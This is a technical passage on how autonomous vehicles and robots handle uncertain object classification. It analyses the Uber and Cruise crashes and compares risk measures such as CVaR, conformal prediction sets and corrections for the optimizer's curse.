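In effect, Uber made false alarms less disruptive by delaying the response to every real emergency by a second, which is about 19 meters at 70 km/h, and relied on the operator to make up for the delay. Yet removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. By a rough calculation, if the SUV had begun braking at once within the same limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at 50 km/h or more, because the braking would still have been building up at impact. If the braking had also been allowed to build up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.

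The Volvo's own emergency braking system might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. In 17 of them, its system avoided hitting her by slowing the SUV enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well the system would have worked.

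### The operator's part and Uber's

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software, rather than the labeling, as the probable cause. It attributed that failure to her phone, which was streaming a television show and distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. When police recreated the lighting conditions four days later, an officer in the SUV could make out a person at the roadside from 194 meters away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

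The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, and by doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months before the crash.

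In its findings, the NTSB treated the labeling as a limitation whose risk Uber had failed to manage. That seems fair for a test car, where engineers expect perception errors and an operator is there to catch them. In a car without an operator to correct the same error, the design of the software would have mattered far more.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed and treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. Uber had also removed the one-second delay before braking and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. The Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, and each car again carried two people.

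Uber ran a version of the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it would have recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber had changed many things at once, so the simulation can't show how much the retained history contributed. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It is therefore unclear whether the software could have managed without the delay at the speeds Uber's cars drove in Tempe.

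### San Francisco: mislabeling a collision

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco mislabeled an event. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 meters (20 feet) while trying to pull over. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

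Before the Nissan hit the woman, Cruise's software had labeled her correctly and correctly predicted that she would leave the taxi's lane in time, so the taxi accelerated toward the crosswalk while she was still in front of it. Koopman thinks this may have broken California law, which requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software didn't act on this because it didn't account for collisions between other road users.

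As in Tempe, the software lost information about a person it had been tracking. After the Nissan struck the woman, the software labeled and tracked her only intermittently, and it last labeled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi still braked because the software detected "occupied space" ahead and treated it as a possible vulnerable road user. This simple form of avoidance needs no label, but the taxi braked so late that it hit her at 30 km/h, less than 1 km/h below its top speed in the approach.

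Cruise called this first impact unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's finding that the taxi would have missed her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software's response to a collision depended on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The taxi would pull over out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others. This time, the software classified the collision as a side impact, although the woman had been in front of the taxi, so the taxi tried to pull over.

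According to Exponent, which The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024) quotes at length, the lidar sensors could no longer detect most of her body just before impact. They detected only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi. A mapping error also contributed, as the software failed to recognize that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

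The taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later, with the woman underneath. It reached 12 km/h. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

The taxi could have gone on for up to 30 meters. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software made another wrong diagnosis, attributing the difference in wheel speeds to a failed sensor. She survived with serious injuries. The Nissan and the first impact must have caused some of them, but Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made them much worse.

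### When pulling over adds to the harm

Cruise designed the pullover to reduce danger and disruption after a collision. Engineers call the state it aims for a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, which doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk.

Suppose, for illustration, a taxi standing in traffic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury during the minute a remote operator needs to check its cameras. Suppose also that moving is certain to cause one if someone is underneath, and is otherwise harmless. Waiting then has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 10,000. The real chance was surely far higher after the taxi hit something that its software had just presumed might be a person. But if the software treats "side impact" as certain and infers that nobody is underneath, it sets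 that chance at zero, and pulling over has the lower calculated harm.

The collision is therefore good evidence that a maneuver meant to reduce risk can increase it if the software doesn't detect who is already being harmed. Cruise updated its collision detection in response and said that a taxi with the new software would have remained stationary.

Another possible remedy, besides better perception, was to keep the car still after the collision. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and not move until its software has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone under the car. A short wait could have been enough here, because Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the taxi was still dragging the woman. One of them recalled seeing her land on the hood and hearing the bumps.

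Waiting can also cause harm. Stalled Cruise taxis had blocked traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. To compare the risks of waiting and moving, a designer needs to know how often each occurs, and Cruise had little data on the rarer one. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total, according to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between about 5% and 40%, so a single case doesn't confirm or refute the estimate. More driving is unlikely to settle the question. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed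 its investigation in January 2025, its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had ceased operations and had no automated cars left on public roads.

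## Measuring risk when the class is uncertain

Cruise's software treated "side impact" as certain, so it did not account for the possibility that a woman was under the taxi. A planner that keeps the class probabilities can account for such a possibility, but each action then has several possible harms, and the planner needs a risk measure to combine them into one number.

### Five values for the same cell

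Suppose a robot plans its route on a map divided into cells. The classifier gives the cell ahead a 90% probability of being road and a 10% probability of being a person. A detour around it costs 20 for certain. Toubeh and Tokekar (2019), in *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation from Deep Learning-Based Perception*, set the cost of driving over road at 1 and over a person at 140. With those costs, the robot could value the cell in five ways:

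- **Most probable label.** The robot treats the cell as road, so it costs 1.
- **Expected harm.** The average cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 140 = 14.9.
- **Expected harm plus a spread penalty.** The robot adds some multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how far the possible costs lie from their average. Here it is 41.7, so adding it once gives 56.6.
- **CVaR.** The robot averages the worst given fraction of outcomes. Half of the worst 20% is the 10% chance of a person, and the other half is road, so the value is (140 + 1) / 2 = 70.5.
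- **Worst case.** The robot uses the highest possible cost, 140.

| Treatment | Value of the cell | Choice | Detours if the person probability exceeds | Value if the classifier states 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | 1 | drive on | 50% | 1 |
| Expected harm | 14.9 | drive on | 13.7% | 1.1 |
| Expected harm + 1 standard deviation | 56.6 | detour | 1.5% | 5.5 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 70.5 | detour | 2.7% | 1.7 |
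| CVaR, worst 1% | 140 | detour | 0.14% | 14.9 |
| Worst case | 140 | detour | 0% | 140 |

With two classes, each treatment amounts to a cutoff on the probability that the object is a person, as cost-based labels do. A designer who thinks the robot should not drive on at 10% may only need to give people a higher weight. With a weight of 1,400, expected harm would be 140.9 and the robot would take the detour without a special risk measure. CVaR is more useful to a designer who accepts the weights but wants extra protection against disasters, or who doubts the probabilities.

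### CVaR as a correction to the probabilities

For a cell with these two possible costs, CVaR is the same as expected harm with a larger probability of a person. If $p$ is the stated probability and $\alpha$ is the worst fraction, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=(1-q)\times 1+q\times 140,\qquad q=\min\left(1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

Averaging over the worst 20% of outcomes raises the 10% chance of a person to 50%, and an even chance of a cost of 1 or 140 averages 70.5. More generally, CVaR and related measures equal the expected cost under the least favorable probabilities in some set, a result from finance that *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) brings to robotics. Using the worst 20% therefore protects the robot against a classifier that understates the chance of a person by up to a factor of five.

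Averaging over the worst outcomes fails when the classifier's error is larger. Suppose the true probability is still 10%, but the classifier outputs 0.1%. Averaging over the worst 1% multiplies that figure by a hundred, which only restores the true probability. The value is 14.9 again, and the robot drives on. It would take the detour only if it averaged over less than about the worst 0.7%. With a well-calibrated classifier, that setting would make it avoid every cell with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a person.

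The worst case has this problem too, even though it ignores the size of the probabilities. Classifiers of this kind usually give every class on their list some probability above zero, so every cell would have the same worst case, and the robot could not tell a clear road from a crowd. It would need a cutoff below which it ignores a class, and the right cutoff depends on calibration.

CVaR doesn't always favor the action that looks cautious, either. In the example of the dark shape on the road, braking carried a 30% chance of a rear-end collision. If the shape has a 2% probability of being a pedestrian and the two possible collisions are independent, CVaR over the worst 20% of outcomes is 9.9 for continuing and 21.0 for braking. The car continues, as it did with expected harm, because CVaR also gives more weight to the rear-end collision.

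### What a sensible risk measure should satisfy

Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. They propose six axioms for setting it:

- **Monotonicity:** if one plan costs at least as much as another whatever happens, it is at least as risky.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a fixed cost raises the risk by exactly that amount.
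- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
- **Comonotone additivity:** if two costs always rise and fall together, their joint risk is exactly that sum.
- **Law invariance:** plans with the same probabilities of the same costs are equally risky.

Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six. Every measure that does is a weighted average of CVaRs over different worst fractions.

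A popular alternative, the average cost plus a multiple of the variance, satisfies only law invariance. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse, but the robot picks the second because the first scores 3.75 and the second 3.44, a result of the first controller's more spread-out costs.

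A penalty on the standard deviation can cause the same problem. If the robot added eight standard deviations to the expected harm of the uncertain cell, the value would be 348.5, more than twice the cell's worst possible cost. If the road became rougher and its cost rose from 1 to 20, the value would fall to 320, because the two possible costs would be closer together.

Other planners use a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the cost exceeds some threshold. If the robot may accept at most a 5% chance of a cost above 100, it has to take the detour. If the limit is 15%, it may drive on, even if the person's weight is raised to 14 million. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for outcomes that vary in severity. When the class is uncertain, the severity of a collision varies, but a limit on the chance of any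 collision applies equally to a person and a cardboard box.

A designer can set separate thresholds for different classes. The planner in *Connecting the Dots* (van der Ploeg, Braat and colleagues, 2023) rates an object as high risk if the classifier's certainty that it is a vulnerable road user and the probability of a collision are both above 5%. It rates an artificial object as low risk only if the object is very small and the classifier's certainty about its class is above 80%. These thresholds make the planner more cautious about people without a full calculation of expected harm.

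The additivity axioms matter when a robot adds up risks along a path. *TravSUITE* (2026), a system for estimating which terrain a robot can cross, calculates CVaR separately for every cell of the map. Suppose a path crosses two cells, each with a 10% chance of being a person. Over the worst 10% of outcomes, each cell has a CVaR of 140, so the sum is 280. That is correct if one object covers both cells, because then both are a person or neither is. If the cells are independent, the CVaR of the whole path is only 154.9. Adding the cells' CVaRs treats all the classifier's mistakes as if they happened together, which exaggerates the risk of a long path past many separate objects.

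For robots that replan as they move, CVaR can also give inconsistent assessments of the same plan. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a plan exceeds a CVaR limit at the start but would meet it one step later, whatever happened in between. To prevent this, they recommend applying the risk measure one step at a time, working back from the end of the plan. The result is harder to interpret than the CVaR of the total cost.

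The axioms also fit money better than harm to people. A deposit can pay for a damaged robot but can't undo a death. A law-invariant measure doesn't account for who suffers the harm, so a planner that always puts a cyclist at risk could score the same as one that divides the risk among everyone on the road. Geisslinger's planner includes an equality term for this reason. If fairness matters, even a measure that satisfies all six axioms would need a similar addition.

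### A spread penalty on aerial images

Toubeh and Tokekar tested a spread penalty on routes for a ground robot guided by a drone. The drone photographs the terrain, and a neural network assigns one of 12 classes to every pixel. A search algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total cost, using this table:

| Class | Cost | Class | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 150 | Car | 90 |
| Person | 140 | Boat | 80 |
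| Bike | 130 | Background | 20 |
| Animal | 120 | Drone | 7 |
| Construction | 110 | Vegetation | 5 |
| Obstacle | 100 | Road | 1 |

These costs would be indefensible as harm weights, because sky has a higher cost than a person. Toubeh and Tokekar set them by hand to produce clear illustrations. They say that in the real world, classes a robot can't drive through, such as animals and cars, would have infinite cost.

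Assigning infinite cost to cars works only if the planner uses the most probable label. If the network gives every pixel even a one-in-a-million chance of being a car, the expected cost of every pixel becomes infinite, and so does its CVaR. The planner then can't use either measure to choose between paths. A designer who wants to use probabilities needs finite weights or a separate rule that forbids certain cells.

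The planner calculates the cost of pixel $x$ as

$$C(x)=L(x)+\lambda V(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the cost of the most probable label, $V(x)$ measures the network's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To estimate $V$, the researchers ran the network several times with a random half of the neurons in some layers switched off, a technique called dropout. They then measured how much the resulting costs varied. In another version, they compared several networks trained on different samples of the data.

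$V$ measures disagreement between runs, not the uncertainty in the class probabilities. If every run gave a pixel a 90% chance of being road and a 10% chance of being a person, $V$ would be zero and the pixel's cost would be 1. The penalty can also be too large: as $\lambda$ grows, the planner eventually chooses the path with the least disagreement, whatever the labels are. It could then drive over a clearly recognized person rather than cross a patch of road on which the runs disagree.

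The researchers averaged the results over 20 test images, with ten random pairs of start and goal for each:

| What the planner used | Path cost it expected | Actual path cost | Surprise factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Network's labels only | 1,490 | 7,925 | 0.591 |
| Labels and dropout uncertainty | 1,346 | 6,911 | 0.484 |
| Labels and disagreement between networks | 1,607 | 7,303 | 0.427 |

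The surprise factor is the gap between the expected and actual cost, divided by the actual cost. Toubeh and Tokekar conclude that accounting for uncertainty could make paths 18% less risky on average. That figure matches the fall in the surprise factor with dropout, from 0.591 to 0.484, but the actual cost fell by only 13%, which closed about a fifth of the gap to the paths planned with true labels. Comparing networks reduced surprise the most but led to higher-cost paths than dropout, so a planner that predicts its costs better can still do more harm.

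Even with dropout, the actual path costs were about five times what the planner expected, probably partly because choosing the path with the lowest estimated cost favors pixels the network has mislabeled as low-cost. The experiment supports using uncertainty in planning, but with this cost table, it can't show how many people a real robot would avoid.

In a follow-up, *Risk-Aware Planning and Assignment for Ground Vehicles using Uncertain Perception*, Sharma, Toubeh and colleagues (2020) kept a similar penalty for finding paths and used CVaR to decide which vehicle should take which path. CVaR there measures the risk that vehicles travel less efficiently than planned, for example by delivering supplies late to a disaster area, so a high score wouldn't necessarily mean that the vehicles are safe for people nearby.

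### CVaR for reading traffic signs

In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023) applied CVaR to classification mistakes. They used estimated fines and damage to tabulate the cost of mistaking each of ten traffic signs for each of the others. As a simulated car approaches a sign, the camera image gets sharper and less noisy. The software estimates how often each sign would come out as most probable, then picks the sign with the lowest CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes.

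When the image was poor, the software often chose "construction", because the car responds to that sign by slowing down and driving carefully, which is sensible even if there are no roadworks. The car took the correct action nearly 20% more often than when it used the most probable label.

However, most of the improvement might come from the method's cost table rather than from CVaR. Choosing the most probable label uses neither, and Liu and colleagues don't report a comparison with expected cost using the same table. They also found that if the car is allowed to act only when the risk is below a strict limit, it decides later and has less time to respond to the sign.

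### Class probabilities in closed-loop driving

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two neural networks, Trajectron++ and HAICU, that forecast the movements of other road users. The networks share a basic design, but HAICU also takes the probability of each class as input. The researchers trained both on driving data that included these probabilities.

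Both networks supplied forecasts to the same planner, which uses a chance constraint to keep the car out of any area where, according to the forecast, a collision would be too likely. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions affected what happened next and the other simulated vehicles reacted. The benchmark, nuPlan, combines several aspects of driving into one score, and higher is better. A third version of the planner assumed that everyone would keep the same speed and direction.

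| Forecast | Score, 3 seconds ahead | Score, 8 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HAICU (trained with class probabilities) | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ (trained without them) | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The standard errors are between 0.04 and 0.06. HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is clear at eight seconds but could be due to chance at three seconds. Its lead over the constant-speed forecast could be due to chance at both times.

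nuPlan supplied no class probabilities, so HAICU had to forecast without them during the driving tests. If class uncertainty contributed to the planner's better driving, it must have done so during training.

Shah and colleagues attribute the better driving to better-calibrated forecasts. HAICU's forecasts were narrower and gave more probability to what happened, but HAICU had no consistent advantage on the study's own measure of calibration error. On nuPlan, its error at three seconds was 0.19, compared with 0.17 for Trajectron++, and at eight seconds both had an error of 0.13.

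The researchers also changed the amount of uncertainty in the forecasts. When they reduced HAICU's covariance, the square of the spread, to a third of its original value, the score rose from 0.73 to 0.77. The rise is about the size of the standard errors, but it suggests that the original forecasts may have been too cautious for this planner. The car made more progress, but the average time to a possible collision fell from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds, a smaller safety margin that a designer concerned mainly with harm might not accept.

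With this planner and an eight-second horizon, the network trained with class probabilities led to better driving than a very similar network trained without them. The study doesn't show that giving a planner class probabilities on the road reduces harm. Testing that would require a closed-loop benchmark with a perception system that supplies the probabilities, which Shah and colleagues propose as future work.

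### Missing classes and robots that stop

Risk measures can give more weight only to outcomes the planner has considered. If a classifier's list contains road, vegetation and background but no people, even the worst case in Toubeh and Tokekar's table is 20.

Disagreement between runs sometimes reveals an object the network fails to recognize. When Toubeh and Tokekar tried their network on images from a different place, it consistently labeled one car as background, but its uncertainty was higher there. A spread penalty would have made a planner more likely to avoid the car despite the wrong label. Disagreement is an unreliable signal, though, because several runs can agree on the same mistake.

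Too much caution can keep a system from doing its task. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car whose only goal was never to crash "would never leave the garage". A milder version of this happened in van der Ploeg and colleagues' simulations, where the car failed to reach its destination in 2 of 108 runs with an obstacle and oncoming traffic. After turning back to avoid the oncoming vehicle, it could end up so close to the obstacle that the penalty for reversing and driving around exactly balanced the benefit of moving on, and it stood still.

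*TravSUITE* deals with this by adjusting the robot's tolerance for risk according to its speed. It lowers the tolerance when the robot is moving fast and gradually raises it when the robot is making little progress. This may work well when the robot has mistaken tall grass for a wall, but it could be dangerous near people, because a robot that has correctly stopped for someone would become more likely to drive forward the longer that person stays there.

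### Sets of possible classes

Conformal prediction can allow for a classifier's miscalibration by giving a set of possible labels that should include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A developer runs the finished classifier on labeled examples kept out of training and records the probability it gives each example's true class. If that probability is at least 0.08% for 95% of the examples, the set for a new object includes every class the classifier gives at least 0.08%. With few examples, the method uses a slightly lower cutoff.

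In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly gave "person" a probability of 0.1%. That is above the cutoff, so the set contains both "road" and "person". If the robot plans for the worst class in the set, it values the cell at 140 and takes the detour. This method works even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the new objects resemble the examples used to set the cutoff.

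Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* when such sets are the right information to give a planner. Calibrated probabilities are best for a planner that minimizes expected harm. For a planner that is meant to keep harm below some level with high probability, they prove that well-designed sets contain all the information it needs, and that it should choose the action whose worst case within the set is least harmful.

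However, a prediction set doesn't distinguish likely classes from unlikely ones. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that this pushes the user toward a worst-case choice. A cell with a 10% chance of being a person and a cell with a 0.1% chance get the same value if both sets include "person". The robot also ignores any class outside the set, no matter how harmful a mistake would be. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) replaces the worst-case rule with one based on CVaR, which minimizes the average harm in the outcomes beyond the set's limit. That makes the planner more conservative, but also sensitive to how bad the rare outcomes are.

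### A test with people hidden behind trees

Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, tested label sets on a simulated robot that had to stay 4 meters from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and 0.5 from trees. For each cell of its map, the robot used the largest distance required by any class in the cell's set. If this left no route to the goal, it explored until it was more certain. The researchers calibrated the sets in 50 simulated environments and tested the robot in 61 others.

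| Treatment | Success rate requested | Successful missions | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | none | 65.6% | 48.9 m |
| Sets from raw probabilities | 85% | 75.0% | 62.5 m |
| | 90% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| | 95% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 85% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| | 90% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| | 95% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |

Most failures of the simpler methods involved partly hidden objects. In one scene, a person stood behind trees, and "tree" was the most probable label. The set based on raw probabilities contained only "tree", so the robot using it came too close. The conformal set also included "person" and "free space", and the robot using that set kept its distance.

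Much of the conformal method's advantage came from longer paths. With an average path of 69.7 meters, raw probabilities succeeded in 93.3% of missions and conformal sets in 95.1%, a difference of about one mission. The stronger argument for conformal sets is that the developer can choose a success rate in advance. With raw probabilities, a developer who asked for 90% would have gotten only 76.7%, and would have learned this only by testing.

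The choice of what to calibrate also matters. If people occupy 1% of the cells on a map, prediction sets that always leave out "person" could contain the true class for 99% of cells. Sundarsingh and colleagues avoid this by counting an environment as a failure if the set for any cell ever omits its true class. Every environment contained a person, so the method couldn't get a high success rate by ignoring people.

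The guarantee doesn't cover objects that return no sensor reading, and it weakens when conditions change. When the researchers varied the number and position of the trees and simulated dusk and dawn, the share of environments in which every set contained the true class fell from 90% to 80%. Missions still succeeded 93% of the time, since a set that omits the true class doesn't always lead the robot too close to an object.

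### Guarantees that hold only on average

An average guarantee can hide a dangerous action. Suppose a car brakes in 90% of cases and is always right to do so, but drives on in the other 10% and is wrong half the time. It is still right in 95% of cases overall. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) calibrates prediction sets so that the guarantee holds separately for each action. In tests on two real datasets, this made the sets more reliable for individual actions while keeping the decisions about as useful.

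Zhu and colleagues' method needs a fixed list of actions, such as a set of medical treatments, so a planner choosing from a continuous range of paths would need to approximate. In a car, the method would best suit a choice among a few broad actions, such as braking, continuing or pulling over. The guarantee can also make a system more conservative, because the system may choose a safe default in borderline cases where a more specialized action would have been better.

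Conformal methods also depend on suitable data. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) objects that real datasets of people's movements are often too small for developers to set aside enough examples for calibration. This is harder still for rare classes, since a developer may have thousands of examples of roads but only a few of people lying on them.

Recent methods update the calibration while the robot is moving. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for navigating crowds, adjusts its safety margins based on the errors in its recent forecasts of people's movements. Under certain conditions, this limits how often, in the long run, forecast errors exceed the margins. But a long-run limit still allows several failures in quick succession if a period without failures offsets them, and one of those failures may involve the first person the robot meets in a new place.

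*CoSMO* (2026) also lets a robot add new classes as it works. It compares labels by the similarity of their meanings, so adding "scooter rider" wouldn't require recalculating earlier scores. This partly addresses the problem of missing classes, but an expert has to supply true labels during operation so that the system can adjust its sets.

CoSMO also has a weakness with objects that fit none of its labels. The set is then empty, so the robot adds no class-based safety margin and relies on its ordinary obstacle map. An unrecognizable object can get a smaller margin than one the system recognizes as harmless. A designer could instead treat an empty set as if it contained every class. This would be safer around strange objects, but the robot would stop or turn back more often.

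## Why minimizing perceived harm favours the classifier's mistakes

In Toubeh and Tokekar's route-planning test, the actual cost of the chosen paths was about five times the planner's estimate. Part of that gap probably arose because a planner that picks the option with the lowest estimated harm from many tends to pick one whose harm it has underestimated, even if its estimates are right on average.

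### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision makers who look for the option with the highest value. It works the same way for a planner that looks for the option with the lowest harm.

Suppose a robot compares ten paths, each of which would really do 10 units of harm. It estimates each path's harm independently, with a normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 3. Any single estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the ten is not. It averages 1.54 standard deviations below the truth, or 10 − 3 × 1.54, which is about 5.4. The robot therefore takes a path that seems to do 5.4 units of harm and does 10. The more paths it compares, the larger the gap:

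| Paths compared | Lowest estimate, on average | True harm of the chosen path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 10 |

The proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it for values, and it carries over to harms. Let $h$ be an option's true harm and $\hat h$ its estimate. Let $c$ be the option the planner chooses and $b$ the one that is truly least harmful. Then

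$$E[\hat h_c]\;\le\;E[\hat h_b]\;=\;h_b\;\le\;E[h_c]$$

The first step holds because the planner chose the lowest estimate, the second because the estimates are right on average, and the third because no option does less harm than $b$.

When all ten paths are equally harmful, the robot loses nothing by picking the one that looks best. The error matters when the planner compares that path with an option whose harm is estimated more precisely. Suppose the robot could also wait, with a known harm of 8 units. At least one of the ten paths will appear to do less than 8 about 95% of the time, so the robot nearly always sets off and does 2 units more harm than it had to. A limit on acceptable harm fails in the same way. A limit of 6 would rule out all ten paths if their true harm were known, but a path can pass when its harm is underestimated.

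The effect shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation of three options. If the true harms are 7, 10 and 13 and the errors are as before, the planner finds the best path 73% of the time and underestimates the harm of its choice by 1.6 on average, not about 0.7 as their original figures implied.

Shared errors also weaken the effect. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field that all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is wrong, all the plans look better or worse together, so choosing among them doesn't select for the error. Similarly, a car that scores a thousand trajectories past the same three objects has far fewer than a thousand independent chances to be wrong, so the last row of the table would exaggerate its problem.

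Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the evidence, including classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, in which the winning bid averaged \$10.01. The review also reports that bidders still made some profit with three or four competitors but lost money with six or seven.

### More options, more wrong labels

The same effect occurs with class labels, where the errors are not normally distributed. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a crowded square and a different person blocks each route, so it should wait. Its classifier mistakes one person in a hundred for a bag, and the robot is willing to push a bag aside. If the classifier makes that mistake on any of the routes, the robot will take that route and drive into the person.

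If there is one route, the robot drives into someone 1% of the time. With ten routes, the chance that the classifier mistakes at least one person for a bag is $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, and with a hundred routes it is 63%. The classifier is 99% accurate in every case, but whenever the robot moves, it moves toward a person the classifier got wrong, so the classifier is always wrong about what is on the route the robot chooses.

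Real bags make it less likely that an object labeled "bag" is a person. If bags block half the routes and the classifier recognizes all of them, only about 1% of the objects it labels "bag" are people. If bags block only one route in a hundred, about half of the objects with that label are people. Average accuracy is therefore most misleading when harmless options are rare, as they are just before an unavoidable collision. Failing to detect a person at all has the same effect as labeling them a bag.

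### Correcting the estimates, and when that fails

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the designer would expect before seeing the estimate. They call this "disciplined skepticism". If both the true harms and the errors are normally distributed, the correction is

$$\text{corrected harm}=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat h-m)$$

where $m$ is the average harm of such paths, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of their true harms and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. The noisier the estimate, the more the formula pulls it toward the average.

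Suppose the true harms vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The fraction is then one half. The lowest of ten estimates averages about 3.5, and the correction raises it to 6.7. The true harm of the chosen path also averages 6.7, so the planner's estimate is no longer too low on average.

If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, the correction doesn't change which path comes first, but it can change the choice between a noisy estimate and a reliable one. If the robot that could wait expects paths like these to do 10 units of harm, give or take 1, the fraction is one tenth, so an estimate of 5.4 becomes 9.5 and the robot waits. For class labels, the prior is the base rate. In a square with one bag for every 99 people, the label "bag" should mean roughly even odds that the object is a bag, and a calibrated probability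 would already show this.

Online experiments, in which companies try many changes to a product and launch the ones that seem to work best, provide good practical evidence for this approach. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that at Meta their version of the correction reduced the bias more than existing methods did, even when its statistical assumptions were substantially wrong. But Meta can learn a prior from many past experiments, while a robot in an unfamiliar place has no such record. Ben-Haim's main question about the remedy is where the distributions come from. In an earlier paper with the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so when someone has selected the best result.

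Ben-Haim suggests an alternative that needs only a rough scale for each error. The designer sets a limit on harm, and the planner picks the action whose harm estimate could be off by the most, relative to its error scale, before the harm exceeds that limit. If the limit is 9, a path with an estimate of 5.4 and an error scale of 3 can tolerate an error of (9 − 5.4) / 3, or 1.2 times its scale. Waiting, with an estimate of 8 and a scale of 0.5, can tolerate 2 times its scale, so the robot waits. If the limit is 8.2, the figures are 0.9 and 0.4, and the robot sets off. The method needs no prior, but the choice depends heavily on the limit.

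A prior also can't correct a mistake the designer doesn't know about. *Decision System Engineering* points out that when options have different biases, selection partly favors the option with the most favorable bias. If a classifier consistently gives people lying down a low probability of being people, the planner will favor paths past them. A correction based on the average error for all pedestrians will be too small, and replanning the route won't help because the classifier will make the same error.

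### Training against a harm classifier

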